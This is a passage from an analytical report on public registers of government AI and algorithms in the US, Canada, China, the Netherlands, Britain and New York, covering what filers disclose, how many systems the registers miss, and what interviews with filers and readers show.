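The uses that agencies excluded from the high-impact category are better evidence. Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can determine that a particular one does not qualify. The 2025 inventory lists 110 such exclusions, about one for every four uses labeled high-impact. Wirtschafter told FedScoop that many agencies justified the exclusion by writing that the system was not the principal basis for a decision.

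Brookings found that 32 uses lost the label between 2024 and 2025, more than half of them with the same explanation. Nine were law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and the 32 include machine-learning tools that sort threats for FBI field offices. These tools resemble the DWP case, since agents still decide what to do but the tools affect what they look at first. The new test also added the label to eight uses, including some in health-care billing and diagnosis.

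#### What the labelled uses report

Brookings also found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about risk measures. A record counts as incomplete if even one required answer is missing, so the figure does not mean that 85% of these systems run without safeguards.

Suppose, for illustration, that a record needs eight answers and that agencies supply each one 80% of the time, independently of the others. The share of records with at least one gap would be

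1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83

An inventory with four-fifths of its answers filled in could therefore produce nearly the same headline result as one that is almost empty. The number of missing answers per record would distinguish them, as would a breakdown by safeguard. The type of safeguard also matters because a missing monitoring plan and a missing appeals route put different people at risk.

Some agencies now declare less than they used to. Friedler noted that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact uses than any other agency, outlined its risk management and its protections for veterans in 2024, but that the 2025 release is less detailed. On the scale, the department's declarations have slipped from "described" towards "named" or "blank". Friedler allowed that it may be taking the same care without publishing the details, but readers cannot tell whether it is.

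#### The April 2026 deadline

In April 2026 agencies had to make their high-impact AI uses meet the minimum practices or end those uses. FedScoop reported that some agencies then added detail to their files, which suggests that at least part of the earlier gap was due to late paperwork.

Other agencies dropped the high-impact label from certain uses, which can improve the statistics without adding a safeguard. In a hypothetical set of 200 deployed high-impact uses, 170 (85%) have missing information. If agencies relabel 50 of those 170 as ordinary uses, 120 of the remaining 150 (80%) are incomplete. Any later compliance figure should therefore come with a count of the uses that left the category and the agencies' stated reasons.

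The Environmental Protection Agency was still revising its file in May. The 2026 inventory is the first whose reporting year includes the deadline. The clearest test will be to trace the 445 uses into that inventory and see which ones now report every practice, which ones agencies retired and which ones lost the label.

### How Canadian records treat uncertainty

Canada's register has no fields for risks or appeals, so a department can declare a system's limits only in the system's general description. Das, Tessono and colleagues read all 409 entries for signs of uncertainty and found three patterns.

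Many entries describe a system tentatively, as a pilot or an experiment, or with phrases such as "may allow". The entries for three commercial tools, Westlaw Edge, Lexis+ AI and Nuix Neo, present them as pilots and describe ongoing evaluations that compare their output with ordinary human work. Entries of this kind are the most useful because readers can later ask for the results of the comparison.

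Other entries understate uncertainty. A system that checks identity documents for social insurance numbers operates automatically "when certain criteria are met", but its entry does not explain the criteria. Poor photographs and new kinds of forgery can cause errors in such checks. Das, Tessono and colleagues argue that such wording leaves the uncertainty to the officers who handle the system's errors.

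The remaining entries describe systems that classify, summarise or group documents only in terms of speed and convenience, although errors in these tasks are unavoidable. Staff who use systems for medical assessment and security screening need to be able to recognise a bad output, but the entries rarely describe how they are trained to do so.

The study gives no count for each pattern, so it cannot show which is typical. One researcher did the first round of coding, and the team settled disagreements by discussion without calculating how often independent readers would agree. That is common in interpretive work, but acknowledging uncertainty is hard to distinguish from playing it down, and other readers might judge differently.

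The first pattern also has a simpler explanation. Many of the systems are still in development, so an official who writes "pilot" may just be reporting the stage. Entries also omit errors partly because the form has no field for them. Das, Tessono and colleagues rightly treat these omissions as a product of the register's design. The omissions are weak evidence about any single department, since some departments may have described the risks in the impact assessments they must publish separately for automated decisions.

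### What Chinese filers declare in private

Every published Chinese record is at step 1, although the unpublished filing behind it may be at step 4 or 5. From the published record, readers can only work out which rules the filer had to follow.

For the algorithm track, the published category narrows this down. Pi and colleagues compared the self-assessment templates for the seven categories. All of them cover risk mitigation and the protection of users' rights. The other requirements vary:

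| Category | Content controls | Diversity of content | Evaluation of decisions | Model security | Data security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised recommendation | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Search | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Content filtering | Yes | | | | |
| Ranking | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Scheduling | | | Yes | Yes | |
| Generative AI for business clients | | | | Yes | Yes |
| Generative AI for the public | Yes | | | Yes | Yes |

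A reader can infer from an algorithm's category which topics its filing had to cover. A food-delivery company that filed a dispatch algorithm, for example, had to describe how it evaluates the system's decisions, a requirement that applies only to the scheduling category. Filers of generative AI systems, which make up 87% of the records, had to cover the security of their model and data. The category does not show what a company wrote on these topics, or whether anyone at the regulator read it closely.

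The separate procedure for generative AI services supports a stronger inference, because officials try the product themselves. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise's article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the process based on Chinese documents and on interviews with lawyers between April and June 2024. The company creates test accounts for the CAC's provincial office. If officials dislike how the model behaves, the company adjusts it and they test again. Some lawyers reported that the CAC hands the testing to outside agencies.

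One of those lawyers pointed out that a company can hardly fail, since it can keep adjusting and trying again. The CAC publishes only the successes, so the lists don't show the failure rate or how many rounds a service needed.

There is no official account of what the testers look for. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content security to come first, which mainly means screening for material that the state forbids. The rules require chatbots to reflect "core socialist values". A record on this list is therefore good evidence that a service passed some official test of its output, but poor evidence about, say, the accuracy of its medical advice. No British or American record can show that a service passed such a test. Bit Wise warns that the lawyers contradicted one another and that procedures kept changing.

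The 2025 national standard, the benchmark for these filings, requires controls throughout a service's life, including audits of training data, monitoring of output and risk management after launch, according to Pi and colleagues. It builds on a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. The 2024 document set numerical criteria for the tests and listed 31 risks in five groups: content that violates core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and output too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical information.

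| Item | Threshold in the 2024 document |
|---|---|
| List of blocked keywords | At least 10,000 |
| Bank of test questions | At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks |
| Acceptable answers | At least 90% of a random sample of 1,000 or more questions |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 in the bank, with at least 95% refused |
| Ordinary questions it should answer | At least 500 in the bank, with no more than 5% refused |

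Individual thresholds may have changed in the 2025 standard, so anyone relying on a particular number should check the current text. The last row is an unusual safeguard because it penalises a model that avoids unsafe answers by refusing too often.

If a filed service met the 2024 thresholds, at least 90% of its sampled answers were acceptable, which allows up to 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. The score also depends on how hard the questions are, and the company supplies its own question bank as part of the filing. A service that scored 91% on hard questions may be safer than one that scored 99% on easy ones. The CAC has the scores and questions, but they are not public.

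## How many deployed systems are missing from the registers

Registers include only systems that somebody chose or had to report, so studies of declared safeguards miss the rest. To estimate what is missing, researchers compare a register with a second list compiled in a different way, such as an auditor's survey or a collection of published cases. A system on the second list that falls within the register's scope but has no record is a gap in the register. The register's coverage is the share of in-scope systems that have a record.

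Two lists of "government AI" rarely cover the same things. One may include pilots and the other only finished systems, or one may include city councils and the other only ministries. A low overlap can therefore mean that the lists have different scopes, not that offices failed to register their systems.

### Norway, the Netherlands and a European list

Das and Guha compared four national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, the European collection of government AI projects. Norway's register matched best by far, containing 48 of the 65 Norwegian systems on the European list. In the Netherlands, they could confirm only nine matches between 1,507 national records and 168 European ones. In the United Kingdom, where the two lists are almost equal in length, they confirmed six.

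These counts are enough for a rough estimate of how many systems exist in total. Biologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. With registers, the first list plays the part of the marked fish:

coverage of the register ≈ matches ÷ records on the second list

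total number of systems ≈ first list × second list ÷ matches

For Norway and the Netherlands this gives

179 × 65 ÷ 48 ≈ 242

1,507 × 168 ÷ 9 ≈ 28,131

| Country | National register | European list | Matches | Share of European list found in register | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 73.8% | 242 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 21.3% | 565 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 | 4.4% | 2,993 |
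| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 5.4% | 28,131 |

Das and Guha did not estimate totals. The last column is a new calculation from their counts. It probably goes further than they would like, because they treat neither list as ground truth and warn that a low overlap may come from different definitions.

The method works if both lists draw on the same set of systems, if being on one list does not affect a system's chance of being on the other, and if the matching finds every true pair. Norway comes closest to meeting these conditions, and its figures suggest that about 60 systems are missing from the national register. Even if the conditions hold, that estimate is uncertain because the second list has only 65 systems. A standard 95% interval for the match share puts the total number of systems between about 216 and 288. The estimate would be too low if some of the Norwegian cases on the European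 list came from the national register, since those cases would match automatically.

The Dutch estimate isn't credible. With only nine matches, the same interval runs from about 15,000 to 53,000, even before accounting for other problems. The estimate also depends heavily on how many pairs the matching missed. Nine more matches would halve it, and it would take 84 matches in total, half of the European list, to bring it down to 3,000. Das and Guha's strict matching suits a study of overlap but inflates an estimate of this kind.

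The bigger problem is scope. The Dutch register takes any algorithm that a public body wants to describe, including programs that follow fixed rules, while Das and Guha kept only those European records in which AI was the main technology. Suppose that only 500 of the Dutch records describe AI, and that only 100 of the European records describe systems that belong in the register. With the same nine matches, the estimate would be

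500 × 100 ÷ 9 ≈ 5,556

Both numbers are hypothetical, but they illustrate how limiting the lists to a common scope could cut the total by four-fifths without adding any matches.

Systems also differ in their chance of appearing on both lists. In the European list's Norwegian section, 69% of the matched records were pilots, compared with 35% of the others. If pilots attract publicity and so reach both lists more often than routine systems, the overlap overstates coverage and the estimate is too low. In the Netherlands, the estimate seems too high because the two lists partly collect different types of system. More than 90% of the Dutch register's unmatched records describe systems in operation, while pilots make up 41% of the European list as a whole. Estimating each type separately and adding the results could reduce both errors, but nine matches are too few to split by type.

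The British figure of nearly 3,000 has the same weaknesses, and another that comes from the filing rules. Central departments and many national agencies must file a record in the British register, but councils need not, so a council's chatbot can be on the European list and missing from the register without anyone breaking a rule. Sorting the 129 unmatched European records by type of organisation would show how many come from bodies that must file.

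### The Dutch audit office's 5%

A survey avoids some of these problems because one office sets the definition and asks every organisation the same questions. The Dutch court of audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer, did this for *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024). It asked 70 central-government organisations to list the AI systems they were using and those they had experimented with in the previous five years. All 70 replied, reporting 433 systems. Only 22 (5%) were in the algorithm register.

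The 5% is a share of all 433 AI systems, though people sometimes quote it as a share of high-risk systems. The organisations classed 30 systems as high-risk. The 433 include 167 experiments that were still running, 141 systems that the organisations had already ended, and only 120 that were in use. The Algemene Rekenkamer didn't report how many of the 22 registered systems were in use. If all of them were, the register covered 18% of the AI in use; otherwise it covered less. The Algemene Rekenkamer also noted that not every AI system had to be in the register.

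The auditors did not check whether the organisations' survey answers were correct or complete. An organisation could not report a system it didn't know about, so the true number of systems was probably higher than 433 and the register's coverage lower than 5%. The survey did not cover military or national-security systems, or AI that officials used on their own initiative.

The 5% is close to the 5.4% in the Dutch row of the table above by coincidence, so it does not confirm that figure. The survey covered only central government in 2024, when the register was less than half its present size, while the European list covers a different mix of organisations and projects.

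#### A rival estimate of 16,000

Two months after the audit, Open State's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) put coverage even lower. Open State, a Dutch foundation that campaigns for open government, used an estimate from the developers of a Dutch human-rights assessment for algorithms. They estimated that a public body has on average about ten "impactful" algorithms, meaning ones that directly affect citizens or businesses, which makes 16,000 across 1,600 public bodies. The register had 286 records in that category on 2 December 2024, so it would have covered 1.8% of them.

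The estimate of 16,000 depends almost entirely on the average of ten algorithms per body. The same developers estimate that small municipalities have around five impactful algorithms and larger ones around twenty. Even if all 342 Dutch municipalities had twenty, they would have 6,840 in total. The other 1,258 bodies would then need to average more than seven each to reach 16,000, and many of them appear to have far fewer.

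The best evidence on missing systems comes from lists that ministries drew up in 2025. The register has four categories: A for high-risk AI systems as the EU's AI Act defines them, B for other impactful algorithms, C for algorithms published voluntarily, and D for exempt algorithms. Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament, covers ten organisations, five of which reported nothing in A or B. The letter reports at least 17 algorithms in those two categories across the ten, fewer than two each on average, although several inventories were unfinished.

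The Tax Administration alone has 84 algorithms in category B, according to the Ministerie van Financiën, the finance ministry. Because the numbers are so uneven, multiplying an assumed average per body by 1,600 can give very different totals depending on the average chosen. A random sample of bodies would need to include enough large agencies to be useful.

Open State's calculation is still a useful challenge to the ministries' low numbers, because those numbers come from organisations that classified their own systems. If the foundation's experts are right about how many algorithms a typical agency runs, the agencies either haven't found the missing ones yet or have put them in the wrong category, and the public lists don't show which.

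#### What has changed since 2024

The register has grown quickly. It had 610 records in December 2024, about 1,000 by September 2025 and 1,507 by mid-2026. This growth does not update the 5%, because most of it may lie outside the organisations that the auditors surveyed. Municipalities had supplied 70% of the records by December 2024, while all the ministries together had published 22. (That number has nothing to do with the 22 AI systems in the audit.)

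Figures from the justice and asylum ministries are a better measure of progress in central government. In Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota bij planning registratie impactvolle algoritmen* (2025), a briefing note from July, officials counted ten high-risk AI systems and 22 impactful algorithms across the two ministries and their agencies. They had published three of the high-risk systems and eleven of the impactful algorithms, or 44% in all. The remaining 18 were due to be published by the end of 2025.

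These ministries' agencies had reported 84 AI systems to the auditors a year earlier. Even if all 32 algorithms on the officials' list were AI, which is unlikely, more than 60% of the 84 would have fallen outside the required categories. The auditors' 5% is the share of all reported AI systems that the public could find in the register, while the officials' 44% is the share of only those algorithms the ministries thought they had to publish.

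Government departments promised to register all their high-risk systems by the end of 2025, but no statute requires them to. In a September 2025 letter to parliament, the state secretary responsible for digital affairs rejected a legal duty for the time being (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). The state secretary is relying instead on agreements between public bodies and on standards that auditors could check, and has asked the government's internal audit service to test how complete and accurate the register is. The result could replace the 2024 figure if the auditors look for unreported systems themselves and don't only ask the organisations again.

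### Checks on American and British lists

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used 11 agencies' inventories to study generative AI. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) shows that the AI uses the agencies reported rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. GAO checked the inventories for duplicate and missing entries and judged the data good enough for a general overview of what the agencies had reported.

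That check can't find a use that an agency never entered in the file. NASA, one of the 11 agencies, listed 18 records in 2024 and 425 the following year, when it began to include research uses. If all 425 had already existed in 2024, the inventory would have covered only 4% of NASA's AI in a year when auditors found the data reliable for their purpose. Nobody knows how many did exist, but the case shows that a file that passes the check may still omit many uses. An agency's later inventory can serve as the second list for its earlier one, at least if the agency explains what it added.

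In December 2023, GAO found that 15 of 20 agencies had submitted inventories with incomplete or inaccurate data. In some cases, officials had listed systems that turned out not to be AI. These extra entries inflate the total, which can hide missing systems. For example, if an agency lists 50 uses, five of which are not AI, and leaves out five real ones, its total still matches the true number of 50.

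The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, keeps its own list of automated decision-making in government, the Tracking Automated Government register, which relies heavily on freedom-of-information requests. Comparing that list with the official register would be a better test than the comparison with the European collection, because the charity concentrates on tools that affect people's rights and benefits, which the official register should contain. This comparison would still miss any tool that nobody asked about, and officials can refuse the requests on much the same grounds that allow them to withhold a record.

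### Private employers in New York

Public registers outside China mostly leave out private companies, although companies also use AI for important decisions. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) that employers and applicants are both using much more AI in recruitment. The Dutch register covers public bodies, so it does not show this increase.

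The best-known test of disclosure by employers is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. It applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants. The city keeps no central register, so anyone counting the employers that comply has to visit their websites.

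For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

The other 95% may not have broken the law. Some employers may not have used automated tools at all. Others may have decided that their tool only informs a recruiter and so does not "substantially assist" the decision. The law leaves that judgement to the employer, and an employer that decides it is out of scope does not have to publish its reasons. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether an employer is complying.

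Coverage here would be the number of employers that published an audit divided by the number that should have. The students counted the employers that published one but had no way to count those that should have. A survey of recruiters, or records from companies that sell hiring software, could provide that number.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office reported on how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, though they had not proved that each employer's tool fell under the law. The gap shows that the number of cases officials find can depend more on how hard they look than on how many employers comply.

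### Unfiled services in China

Pi and colleagues note that Chinese regulators use the filing system to find illegal and non-compliant services, and a missing filing can keep a product off the market. Companies there have a far stronger reason to file than Dutch agencies or New York employers do. China's register should therefore cover a larger share of deployed systems, at least among well-known products that need an app store and paying customers.

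The CAC does not publish an estimate of how many services operate without a filing. Its campaign against AI abuses allows an indirect estimate of one part of the gap, the apps that call a filed model but have not registered. By the end of June 2026, 598 apps that call a filed model had registered, 68 of them in the last two months. After the CAC reported the campaign's results in July, another 357 registered in four months. That is 221 more than the 136 expected at the earlier pace.

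Suppose all 221 had been online before July without registering. Then the list had covered at most

598 ÷ (598 + 221) ≈ 73%

of the apps that should have been on it. The figure would be higher if some of the 221 were new products, as some surely were, and lower if many apps remain unregistered.

The second possibility may be the larger. The campaign's total of more than 14,000 products covers many kinds of violation, so it isn't a count of unfiled services. But if even one in ten was an unregistered app, there would be more than 1,400 of them, compared with the 955 apps that had registered by the end of October. A breakdown of the total by type of violation would be more useful for measuring coverage than more filing lists.

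### Telling the causes apart

A system can be missing from a register because the law exempts it, the register's definition doesn't cover it, the filer judged it out of scope, or nobody filed a required record. These causes need different remedies, and only some of the causes are visible to outsiders.

| Cause | Example | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Legal exemption | AI at the US Defense Department | Which bodies are exempt, but not how many systems they have |
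| Narrow definition | Statistical models at the Dutch statistics office | The rule, and sometimes the number of systems outside it |
| Filer's own judgement | A New York employer that considers its tool merely advisory | Very little, unless the filer publishes its reasoning |
| Missing or late filing | The 18 unpublished algorithms at the Dutch justice and asylum ministries | The number, if the filer publishes a complete list of what is due |

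Exemptions are the easiest gap to identify, but the systems they leave out are the hardest to count. American inventories cover only unclassified and non-sensitive uses, so an agency that follows the rules may still have systems it doesn't list. A second list often omits the same systems. The Dutch audit left out military and national-security systems, and freedom-of-information requests won't uncover most of them either. When two lists omit the same type of system, comparing them doesn't reveal the omission and makes coverage look more complete than it is.

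Dutch justice ministry officials accept that publishing a police algorithm may in exceptional cases undermine an investigation, and they decide case by case what to make public. A shortened record would still show readers that an algorithm exists. If an agency withholds the whole record, readers can't tell whether it did so deliberately or forgot to file. A register could fix this by publishing the number of records each organisation withholds, without revealing the algorithms' names or purposes.

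The effect of a narrow definition is easier to see when an agency explains what it left out. The Dutch competition authority told the economy ministry that it had about 50 algorithms in categories C and D and none in A or B, the categories that must be registered. It had published two of them voluntarily and planned to add 10 to 20 more. The register therefore listed about 4% of the authority's algorithms, although none that had to be registered were missing. The Dutch statistics office also reported no algorithms that had to be in the register, but it was considering whether to publish some that affect individual people or businesses indirectly.

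The filer's own judgement causes researchers the most trouble, because they can't easily tell honest confusion from convenient classification. A high-risk label brings strict EU requirements. "There is a drive not to classify AI systems as risky," Ewout Irrgang of the Dutch audit office told NOS, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). American agencies have a similar incentive when they decide whether a use is high-impact. These incentives don't prove that anyone deliberately misclassified a system, and the Dutch auditors did not recheck the classifications.

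There is better evidence that agencies are confused about which tools count. Dutch agencies use risk-selection tools to decide which applications or files an official should examine, and parliament has asked for these tools to be in the register. Researchers who studied the tools for a group of public service agencies suspected that the agencies do not recognise all of them as risk selection, because the line between ordinary sorting and sorting by risk is unclear. The interior ministry told parliament in its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) that it had drawn the same conclusion from its own conversations with agencies. The researchers' study was small, and its findings can't be generalised to all agencies. Still, an agency that doesn't recognise a tool as risk selection may leave it out of the register without meaning to hide it.

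The Dutch data protection authority also found that organisations often label AI systems as mere algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). This mistake does not necessarily keep a system out of the Dutch register, which accepts both. It would matter much more for the EU database of high-risk AI, because owners would not register a system there if they did not consider it AI. Researchers could look for such cases in the Dutch register by reading the descriptions of category B records and checking whether the software learns from data.

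Failures to register can be counted only if someone has listed the algorithms that had to be registered. The Dutch enterprise agency, RVO, set up a task force that found 38 algorithms in operation up to the end of March 2025. RVO published nine of them, one in category A, four in B and four in C. A letter from the economy ministry does not explain how RVO classified the other 29, so they could be exempt, optional to register or overdue. By contrast, the institute that handles claims for earthquake damage from gas extraction reported six algorithms in category B, had published four and expected to publish the other two before the end of 2025. The economy minister warned that registration takes up the time of scarce IT staff, who also have to modernise old systems.

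People affected by an unregistered tool can rarely report that its record is missing, because they may not know the tool exists. The agencies in the risk-selection study told the researchers that they did not mention in decision letters when risk selection had played a part, although several were working on doing so.

A researcher with a list of unmatched systems can still narrow the causes considerably by checking first whether the organisation has a duty to file, then whether the system was in use when the register was last updated and fits the written definition. In the British case, this would mean going through the 129 unmatched European records one at a time. The systems that pass these checks are possible failures to file, and the quickest way to shorten that list is to ask each department why the system has no record.

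## What filers and readers say in interviews and surveys

Researchers have interviewed and surveyed the people who write register records and the people meant to read them, mostly about existing records and seldom about missing ones. The studies are small and rely on volunteers, but they are the best available evidence on why so many records are vague, because the records rarely include a reason.

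### Dutch officials and watchdogs

For *Algorithm Registers* (2025), Nieuwenhuizen interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands and analysed 33 policy documents. Some interviewees worked for public organisations that fill the registers, and others for oversight authorities and campaign groups, which could use the records to hold those organisations to account.

Nieuwenhuizen found that public bodies are selective about what they disclose, and that overseers and campaigners do not currently find the registers useful. According to figures that Peljto and colleagues cite from the study, more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5% of entries included a fundamental-rights assessment.

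Both figures are probably out of date, because the national register has more than doubled in size since December 2024. The 5% also counts only assessments that a reader could find, and the register accepts minor algorithms that hardly need an assessment.

To complete a record, officials have to work out whether the system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. Nieuwenhuizen calls this a potential disciplining effect and concludes that registers are a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", although not yet a meaningful tool for transparency. According to Peljto and colleagues, Van Vliet and colleagues reported something similar in 2024 from six case studies at Dutch public organisations.

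The benefits that officials report in interviews are best described as potential. Officials who have just spent weeks on a form have some reason to believe that it helped them, and an interview can't establish whether they changed anything about the system afterwards.

### What readers of the Dutch register wanted

The ministry behind the Dutch national register commissioned a study of readers from ICTU, a foundation that runs digital projects for the Dutch government. For the resulting report, *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a researcher held 43 conversations with 50 people in May and June 2023 and watched them click through the website. ICTU then counted how many people had expressed each common view.

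| View | People, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The register's aims and audiences are unclear, and it achieves none of its possible aims | 31 |
| It is not yet much use to me as a citizen | 28 |
| The texts are hard to read and full of jargon | 28 |
| It is a good initiative | 27 |
| The law should make registration compulsory | 27 |
| Too few algorithms are registered | 24 |
| The quality of the answers that organisations write themselves is a worry | 19 |
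| The number of empty fields is a worry | 18 |

The study's opening summary is more positive. It describes most respondents as finding the register clear, easy and reliable, which is hard to reconcile with 31 people thinking it was failing at every aim it might have. Perhaps they liked the website but doubted that the register was achieving its purpose.

These counts are best treated as minimums. The researcher did not ask everyone every question, so some of the 32 people who didn't complain about empty fields may have had the same complaint without mentioning it. The researcher also belonged to the register's own project team, which probably made some people more polite. Only four of the 43 conversations were with ordinary citizens, so most of those who found the register of little use "as a citizen" must have been professionals imagining themselves in that role.

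Some of the complaints are now dated. The register had opened only six months earlier with 109 algorithms, so worries about its size were natural. The complaint about unclear audiences remains more relevant. Rotterdam's own auditors concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was supposed to inform.

Several respondents knew of algorithms that had gone through a data-protection assessment, but the register didn't show it. This is direct evidence that a blank field sometimes means an assessment was done but not recorded. Respondents suggested requiring filers to choose a reason for each blank, such as "not relevant", "not done" or "in progress". This would be an easy change and would make the records much better evidence, since researchers could then count the assessments marked "not done".

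Seven of the 50 people wondered why an organisation would publish a sensitive algorithm when doing so mainly brings questions and trouble. That is a small share, but their remark fits Nieuwenhuizen's finding that public bodies choose what they disclose.

Twenty people questioned whether the algorithm was the right thing to register and would have preferred the whole chain of decisions around it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), by de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, shows why that might matter. The team worked with four municipal staff and four people from ombudsmen's offices and civil society organisations to map Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility. Caseworkers in one Dutch city consult it before they decide on a claim.

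In its fairly detailed record of Avola, the city describes the datasets, the caseworker's discretion, the complaints procedure and the relevant articles of law, and says it has done both a data-protection and a fundamental-rights assessment. But the participants' maps included hazards that de Troya and colleagues could not have found from the record alone. A claimant might wrongly lose a benefit, the system's performance might decline over time, or someone might have no workable way to contest a bad decision.

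The team did not establish that any of these possible failures had happened, and it did not interview Avola's developers or any welfare claimants. Still, the example is a reason not to blame every omission on lazy filers, because a record can have every box filled in and leave out how the parts might fail together.

### What American vendors disclose

A public body that buys its software can only record what the vendor has told it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what vendors tell public bodies in the United States. It cites 2018 work by Brauneis and Goodman, who sent open-records requests to 42 US agencies and found that governments consistently lacked basic information about their own systems, including the training data.

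The GovAI Coalition, founded in 2023 as a group of American state and local governments, tried to fix this with a form called the AI FactSheet. It has 23 open-ended questions about what a product does, how the vendor built it and how well it works. The Coalition keeps a searchable collection of completed forms, and vendors must submit one to join. Its reviewers mainly check that the form is complete and leave buyers to judge the quality of the answers.

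Kuehnert and colleagues analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the forms separately on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, and settled disagreements by discussion.

Vendors did best at explaining their product's intended use and its limits, where 16 of the 39 forms got the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, ten got the middle one, and seven gave a substantive answer. One vendor wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. Even vendors with middling scores seldom explained where the data came from. For instance, a maker of software for reviewing building permits said it had used municipalities' old project files but did not name the municipalities.

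Answers about testing gave about as little detail. Twenty-one forms reported no performance results, and eighteen of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number for it. Others gave a number without describing the test behind it, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a city comparing two products had no common test to rely on.

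One vendor answered the question about performance by citing a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it takes to write a report. A busy department would also want to know how many of the faster reports contained mistakes. Vendors rarely volunteered figures that would reveal weaknesses.

#### Why the answers are vague

In the interviews, vendors described the form as a way to win customers. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. The Coalition encouraged this by making the forms searchable, since a form may be the first thing a buyer sees about a product. Some buyers also wanted a sales pitch. One agency employee cared only whether the AI solved the problem, not how it worked. Others wanted evidence about training data and risk. Vendors had to write one text for all these buyers, and it was easiest to write an advertisement.

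Vendors also worried about who else would read the information they provided. American freedom-of-information laws let anyone request government documents, and one vendor said "everything's FOIAed" and could end up with a competitor. Another was unwilling to describe its methods because they gave it an edge over other companies.

Some vendors didn't have the answers because a company that builds its product on a model such as GPT-4 usually can't see that model's training data, even if it is willing to share information. Several interviewees suggested adding a standard option for common underlying models, which would save time and show buyers how many of their products depend on the same model.

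Legal caution explains a refusal to publish methods better than it explains a missing accuracy figure, because a vendor can state an error rate without revealing how the product works. Some of the 21 vendors with no results may have run no serious tests, or may have disliked what they found, and interviewees are unlikely to volunteer either. The interviews establish that legal and commercial worries are real, but not how much of the non-disclosure they explain.

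Some of the 39 forms are public and others have restricted access. If fear of competitors is the main reason the forms contain little about testing and data, the restricted ones should contain noticeably more. Kuehnert and colleagues do not compare the two groups. The comparison would be quick, though 39 forms may be too few for a firm answer. Asking the 21 vendors for their results under a confidentiality agreement would be better still.

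The sample also leaves out the largest suppliers. The largest firm among the vendor interviewees had 51 to 200 employees, and most had 50 or fewer. Companies such as Microsoft and NEC, which appear repeatedly in the federal inventory, have large legal departments and may be more careful or more forthcoming. Participants came from the Coalition or from agencies already evaluating or using AI, and the research team volunteered with the Coalition. This group has an unusual interest in disclosure, so vendors outside it would probably not write fuller answers on a voluntary form.

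Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating the form as the start of a conversation. An official who reads that a vendor controls bias through "a mandatory human review process" can ask who does the reviewing and what happens when a reviewer objects. In one case, an agency told a vendor to do its best and assured it that the form was not a trap, and the two used the vendor's imperfect answer as a starting point for improving the system. This is sensible advice for a buyer, but it doesn't help someone who reads a public register and has nobody to ask, which may be why 18 of ICTU's respondents wanted contact details to be compulsory.

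#### The gap in China

No comparable study seems to exist of the companies that file in China. The closest is Bit Wise's 2024 interviews with lawyers, which concerned official testing and revealed little about how companies write their filings. The American findings apply only in part. A Chinese company sends its full filing to the regulator in private, so it has less reason to fear that competitors will read it. But a company that builds on someone else's model would face the same gaps in what it knows, and one that needs approval to launch has a strong incentive to write whatever will secure it. It is unclear whether the private filings are more candid than American forms. Finding out would have to start with interviews with compliance staff at Chinese companies.

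### Britain's evaluation of public trust

Of the countries in this group, only Britain's government set out to measure how its records affect the public. The Government Digital Service reports in its roadmap for digital government that in March 2026 it evaluated how well the records increase public understanding of, and trust in, the government's algorithmic tools. It says the evaluation provided insights for future reporting.

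The entry gives no sample or results, and the only method it describes is an analysis of published records. The full evaluation doesn't appear to be public, so it can't yet serve as evidence that the records raise trust or that they fail to.

The described method also doesn't suit the question. Analysts can judge whether records are clear and complete by reading them, but to learn whether a record changes anyone's trust, they would have to show it to people. A simple trial would give one group a record and another group only a short description of the tool, then ask both the same questions. It should include at least one record of a tool that readers may dislike, such as the fraud model for benefit advances. An honest record of a worrying system ought to lower some readers' trust, and a government that counted this as a failure would have an incentive to make its records blander.

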